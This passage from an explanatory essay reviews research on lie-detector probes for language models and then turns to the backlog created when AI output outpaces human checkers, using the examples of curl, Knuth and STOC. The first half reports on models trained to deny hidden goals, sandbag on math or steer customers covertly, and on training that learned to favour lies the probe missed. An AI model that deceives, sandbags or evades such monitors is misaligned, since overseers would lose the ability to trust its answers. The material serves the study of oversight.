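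| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | Area under the curve, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 81% | 65% | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe classified answers as lies or honest hardly better than guessing, yet it still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time. So much of its failure came from a threshold for calling an answer a lie that no longer fitted. A checker facing a new kind of lie wouldn't know where to move the threshold without labeled examples.

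The kind of lie had also changed, along with the training. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions scored 50% and 51%, so these two detectors evidently fail on this sort of denial whether or not the model was trained to make it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 85% on the prompted version, so its decline does seem to be due to training.

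The judge did best on the trained models, with 82%. But the selection of examples favored it, because every lie in the test came with reasoning that revealed what the model believed. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors could still be useful as one of several auditing tools, but that no detector can support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal".

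### Larger probes

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues got much better results on most of the same designs. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations of 28 kinds. Their most elaborate probe read activity from several layers of the model and many words at once, and they tested it on seven of the secret-keeping models and one they had made themselves. Its area under the curve was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hid the user's gender.

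The larger probe may not fully explain the high scores. The researchers also asked each model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method and the probe both had a median score of 0.91. The researchers also left out unclear cases, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

The weakest result, 0.63, was for the model that underperforms on math. The result rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior. The researchers suggest that without such a reminder, the model may not believe it has the goal it denies.

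A similar effect appeared in the eighth model, which steered business customers toward a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. When the model denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies with a 2% false-alarm rate. It flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users, but an auditor who questioned it only in that setting would wrongly conclude that it had no such goal.

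The probes also detected falsehoods that nobody had created for an experiment. Some models developed in China repeat false official positions on politically sensitive subjects. The probes achieved an area under the curve of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest of six such models. However, this test included only answers that an AI judge had rated either extremely deceptive or fully truthful.

### Lie detectors in training

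A lie detector can also help developers train a model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which a probe sends suspicious responses to an expensive, reliable reviewer and the rest to a cheap one who can be fooled. The simulated reviewers preferred a lie to the truth about 73% of the time when the probe had missed the lie, and 12% when the probe had flagged it.

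The main measure was undetected deception, the share of the trained model's responses that were deceptive but that the probe didn't flag. With a probe set to catch 99% of lies during training, undetected deception fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend. With probes that caught at most 70% of lies, the evidence for any trend was weak.

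Much of the improvement with size came from the producers. Before this training, the smallest models deceived in around 80% of their responses and the largest in fewer than 20%. Some of the small models' "deception" may have been confusion, since they tended to invent details. The probes had little room to improve, because they already separated lies from truthful responses almost perfectly at every size.

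Developers train a reward model to imitate the reviewers' preferences, then train the main model to score highly with it. When the probe caught 80% of lies or fewer, a larger reward model also did harm, because it more often scored undetected lies above the truth. With a probe that caught 60% of lies, the average lie would rank below the truth about 64% of the time, but the reward model can learn to favor the kinds of lies the probe tends to miss. In one experiment at that setting, a model with 70 billion parameters was deceptive in 78% of its responses after training.

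A probe can catch most lies without many false alarms only if its training data resembles the conversations it checks. When set to catch 90% of lies, probes trained on similar conversations wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful responses from models with more than 1 billion parameters. For Qwen models, probes trained on a different dataset wrongly flagged more than 30%. If one response in 20 were a lie, about 61% of flagged responses would be lies at a false-alarm rate of 3%, but only about 14% at 30%.

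### Prompted and spontaneous lies

The near-perfect detection in that study was mostly of lies that researchers had asked for. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues usually told the two Llama models to deceive, but sometimes the models did so without being told. These spontaneous lies made up 9% of the deceptive responses from the 8-billion-parameter model and 4% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model.

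The researchers compared each lie with a truthful response to the same situation. Their probes scored the lie higher 90% to 100% of the time when it was prompted, but only 53% to 72% of the time when it was spontaneous, where guessing would give 50%. At its normal threshold, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. The overall scores were still 0.94 and 0.98 because spontaneous lies were so rare in the test.

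The missed lies were often subtle, and some were hardly lies. In one case, an AI coordinating food deliveries to refugee shelters knew that recent deliveries contained only 60% of the promised supplies. Its "deceptive" response made up a figure of 82% for commitments met, but then disclosed the 40% shortfall. An AI judge had labeled the responses, and nobody had established that the model believed its made-up figure was false. The researchers therefore don't treat the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken.

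There is good reason to distrust a lie detector's high scores on prompted lies. A model told to deceive may do so more blatantly than one that deceives on its own. If the instruction is still in the conversation, a probe may learn to recognize the instruction instead of the lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones almost perfectly, while probes trained on instructed lies did worse on spontaneous ones. Spontaneous lies would therefore make better training data, but they are harder to collect because models seldom lie unprompted.

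A single detector may not be enough for every kind of lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the best single probe improved the area under the curve by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The researchers chose those probes after seeing the results, whereas a real checker may not know which type of deception to expect.

Prompted tests can also understate the checker's accuracy. A model told to play a character may sincerely adopt the character's beliefs, in which case a detector that correctly judges it honest is marked wrong. The larger concern is that Cooney and colleagues didn't train any models to defeat their detectors. A producer trained to do so could be much harder to catch than one that is only told to lie.

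### The decline of visible reasoning

The best-performing judge in *Did you lie?* relied on models writing out their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that this evidence might be fragile. The UK AI Security Institute's tests now support this warning, and Taylor and colleagues write that some properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

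Models need written reasoning less than they used to. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which models had to solve math problems without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. A checker can therefore no longer assume that a model had to write down the important steps of a task that hard, although the result doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra hides anything.

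Probes could do some of the judge's work because they don't need the model to write anything revealing. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues removed the written reasoning in their main tests of hidden beliefs, and their probes still did well. But probes also lose some accuracy without the reasoning. When the researchers left it in for the multiple-choice test with hints, the probes' scores improved for every model they tested this way.

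## The cost of checking when output is plentiful

A probe can screen a model's answers automatically, but in most domains a person eventually has to read something, such as a proof, a suspicious file or a reviewer's comment. The last point Wentworth and Christiano disputed was how much effort each check takes. Even if each check is quick, outputs can arrive faster than anyone can check them.

### How a backlog grows

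Suppose eight analysts write reports, one editor checks them, and everyone works 40 hours a week. Then they all get AI tools, which cut the time to write a report to a tenth and the time to check one to half.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to write a report | 20 | 2 |
| Hours to check a report | 2 | 1 |
| Reports written per week | 16 | 160 |
| Reports the editor can check per week | 20 | 40 |
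| Reports added to the backlog per week | 0 | 120 |

After ten weeks, 1,200 reports are waiting, which is 30 weeks of work for the editor. This happens even though the editor works twice as fast as before and checking a report still takes less time than writing one. If the editor catches 90% of the flawed reports they read but can read only a random quarter of all reports, they catch 22.5% of the flawed ones.

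Suppose producers work a total of *P* hours and checkers *H* hours, and each artifact takes *p* hours to produce and *c* hours to check. The checkers keep up only if *c*/*p* is at most *H*/*P*. With eight analysts to one editor, checking can take at most an eighth as long as writing. Checking took a tenth as long before the tools arrived, and now takes half as long. So checking has to be faster than producing by a large enough factor to make up for the shortage of checkers.

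### Curl's vulnerability reports

A person who looks for flaws in curl is checking its code, but curl's maintainers then have to check the resulting report. Until the end of January 2026, curl paid rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides for a talk, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg describes an AI-written report about a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. In 2025, fewer than 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years.

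Stenberg first tried to discourage such reports. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Reporters he banned could open new accounts the next day. Eventually curl stopped paying rewards.

The reports kept coming, but they became much better. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and that high volume combined with high quality is a much harder problem. According to his slides, each report takes hours to days of work, and better reports take longer. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a nonexistent function fairly quickly, but has to work out whether a real defect could hurt anyone. The October 24, 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, mentioned about ten new reports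 a day for several days.

In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The project had signed up for a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source software. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

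The last report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Overall, 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 reports as low severity, but the maintainers still had to assess each one. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the problems remained unfixed, and the maintainers had not yet analyzed 23 ordinary bugs from the same package.

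Curl can't simply refuse minor reports. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that if curl doesn't register a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else will register it. Since late October, curl has instead handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people can help. He acknowledges that this doesn't reduce the work per report, and that it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix.

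The curl maintainers also accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. When it ended, he knew of no harm to users but said it was too early to be sure. A longer pause would be riskier. In October, curl fixed a high-severity vulnerability, only its third since 2021, and *Daniel's week* for November 14, 2026 credits Anthropic with finding and reporting it.

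Stenberg's slides list more than two dozen other projects with similar problems, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of his posts, mentions an informal poll in which dozens of projects reported the same trend. A poll like this can show that the problem is common, but not how much extra work it causes.

The slides also include an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent 30 minutes on each, the review would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. A team that sorted the findings first could spend much less but might discard some that mattered.

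### Repeated reports and Knuth's pause

The computer scientist Donald Knuth has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years. For certain books, the first reader to find an error traditionally receives a credit of $2.56, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #7* (2026). But in November 2026, Knuth announced in *Moratorium* (2026) that he will not look at any report submitted after 25 November until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the book concerned.

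Knuth writes that AI lets readers submit error reports much faster than he can read them, and that he insists on verifying everything carefully himself. A random sample suggested that the vast majority of recent reports described errors that others had already reported, though he doesn't complain that the reports are false.

When many readers run similar models on the same text, they are likely to report the same errors. If a book contains 100 unknown errors and 50 readers each report 40 of them, Knuth receives 2,000 reports of at most 100 errors, so at least 95% are repeats. An updated list of known errors would let readers remove repeats from their reports before submitting them, which would take each reader little time and save Knuth a lot of it.

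Knuth's *Recent News* (2026) still asks readers to check some of his hardest exercises, and to write to him even if they find nothing wrong, because he suspected that nobody had been motivated enough to examine the details. The same page thanks a reader who used Claude to find a serious bug in one of his programs. AI has made errors in his work much easier to find, but Knuth still has to confirm them.

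### Conference submissions

Conferences face the same imbalance. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it significantly easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list of submissions has 1,665, or about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members, compared with about eight if there were 800.

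STOC's new rules limit each author to five submissions, which are public and name their authors. Each submission also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and a reviewer may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

Watching one video for every listed paper would take at least 555 hours, but reviewers don't have to watch any of them. Under the rule, every group of authors has to spend time making a video, while reviewers spend time only when they think a video will help. AI can prepare the slides, but a human author has to present them. A good talk is evidence that the author understands the paper, but it isn't evidence that the proofs are correct.

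Submissions more than doubled despite the rules, though they might have grown faster without them. STOC reports that submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

ICLR also limits submissions, and one of its rules ties the number of papers to the supply of checkers. An author may submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of the previous year's submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The conference rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members. But the organizers say many of these submissions were excellent, so the rule will probably keep out some good work. They also acknowledge that it gives people a reason to list a qualified reviewer as an author even if that person contributed nothing.

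### Checking AI output at work

Office workers now often have to check AI output that they requested themselves. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh argues that people usually know when they have finished creating something but not when to stop checking, because they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take.

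Suppose there is a 20% chance that a document contains a serious error, and each careful reading has a 50% chance of finding it. After one reading that finds nothing, the chance of an error is still about 11%. After a second it is about 6%, and after a third about 3%, if the readings are independent. The chance never reaches zero, so the reader has to decide when another reading is no longer worth the effort.

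Feigh adds that checking can feel unproductive when it usually finds nothing, and that people may gradually become less vigilant. Airport screeners, for example, miss unusual threats more often than common ones. She also cites an analysis of 86 studies, which found that people remember what they produced better than what they only read. This could put someone who checks an AI draft at a disadvantage to someone who wrote the document.

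Research on programming gives mixed results on whether AI saves time overall. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026), a review of the evidence, compares field experiments in which developers with AI completed 26% more tasks per week with a randomized trial in which AI slowed developers down by 19%. In separate data from software teams, time spent in code review rose by 441%, though this could reflect longer waits as well as more careful reading.

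In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it. That figure covers the whole task, including writing instructions and waiting for the model, so it doesn't isolate the time spent checking. The AI tools are also old now. Michels and colleagues suggest that AI saves time on new code but saves less, or even adds time, on mature projects, though no study in their review was designed to test this.

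Between mid-2025 and early 2026, people began reviewing a larger share of AI-written changes in public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged AI-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. However, in 40.1% of AI-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the AI to write it, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. So whether people review AI code more or less than human code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

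### AI on the checker's side

AI has also done a lot of useful checking for curl. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections when he was ending the rewards. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), he credits AI tools with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the findings were confirmed vulnerabilities. AI tools also comment on proposed changes to curl alongside human reviewers, and automatic tests can reject a faulty change before a maintainer spends time on it.

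A filter could also help with the backlog. Suppose 16 of the 160 reports that reach the editor each week are important, and the editor has time to read 40. Choosing 40 at random would turn up about four important ones. An AI filter that passes 90% of the important reports and 10% of the rest would leave about 29 to read, including 14 of the important ones. The editor could read them all, but the filter would reject one or two important reports each week.

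For curl, such a filter would have to judge importance, which AI still does badly. Stenberg says that both AI tools and human reporters struggle to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Reporters could also have their own AI rewrite a report until it passed the filter.

A flood of error reports may end on its own as the remaining errors run out. Stenberg expects vulnerability reports to slow eventually, and says new findings already tend to be less serious. But people will keep producing new papers and code, which can contain new errors.

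### Moving the cost to the producer

When reports took a long time to write, the effort discouraged people from sending weak ones. Suppose a reporter spends *c* to write a report that has a probability *p* of being right, and gains *R* if it is. Sending it pays only if *p* is greater than *c*/*R*. If *R* is $500 and *c* is $100, the report needs more than a 20% chance of being right. If AI cuts *c* to $1, it needs only more than a 0.2% chance.

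A deposit *d* that the reporter loses if the report is wrong raises the threshold to

(*c* + *d*) / (*R* + *d*).

In this example, a deposit of $50 raises it from 0.2% to about 9%, and restoring the original 20% would take about $124. But somebody still has to read each report to decide whether to return the money. A deposit would also discourage volunteers who gain little from reporting a flaw. Curl's maintainers decided against charging for reports, partly because handling payments from many countries would create more work. And if reporters lost their deposits only when nothing was wrong, this would have done little to discourage the batch of 45, since 41 of those reports identified real problems.

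Another option is to require a working demonstration of the flaw. This works against invented flaws if the checker runs the demonstration instead of just reading a description of it. But it no longer does much to limit the number of reports. Stenberg writes that demonstrations used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's work and now take "just a prompt or two". Anthropic's reports came with demonstrations, and most were still ordinary bugs. A demonstration can show that an odd combination of options makes curl misbehave, but not that anyone would use that combination.

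A machine-checked proof saves the checker more work. If conferences required one for every theorem, reviewers would spend much less time looking for errors, but they would still have to check the formal statement and decide whether the result is worth presenting. ICLR's organizers call judgments of a paper's significance entirely subjective.

Quotas work even when output takes almost no effort to produce. Curl now allows each contributor only two open code proposals at a time, and STOC's limit of five papers gives authors a reason to pick their best. Quotas are easy to evade if people can open new accounts, as the reporters Stenberg banned could. STOC makes evasion harder by requiring every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the paper. Quotas also hold back a contributor with ten good changes as much as one with ten bad ones.
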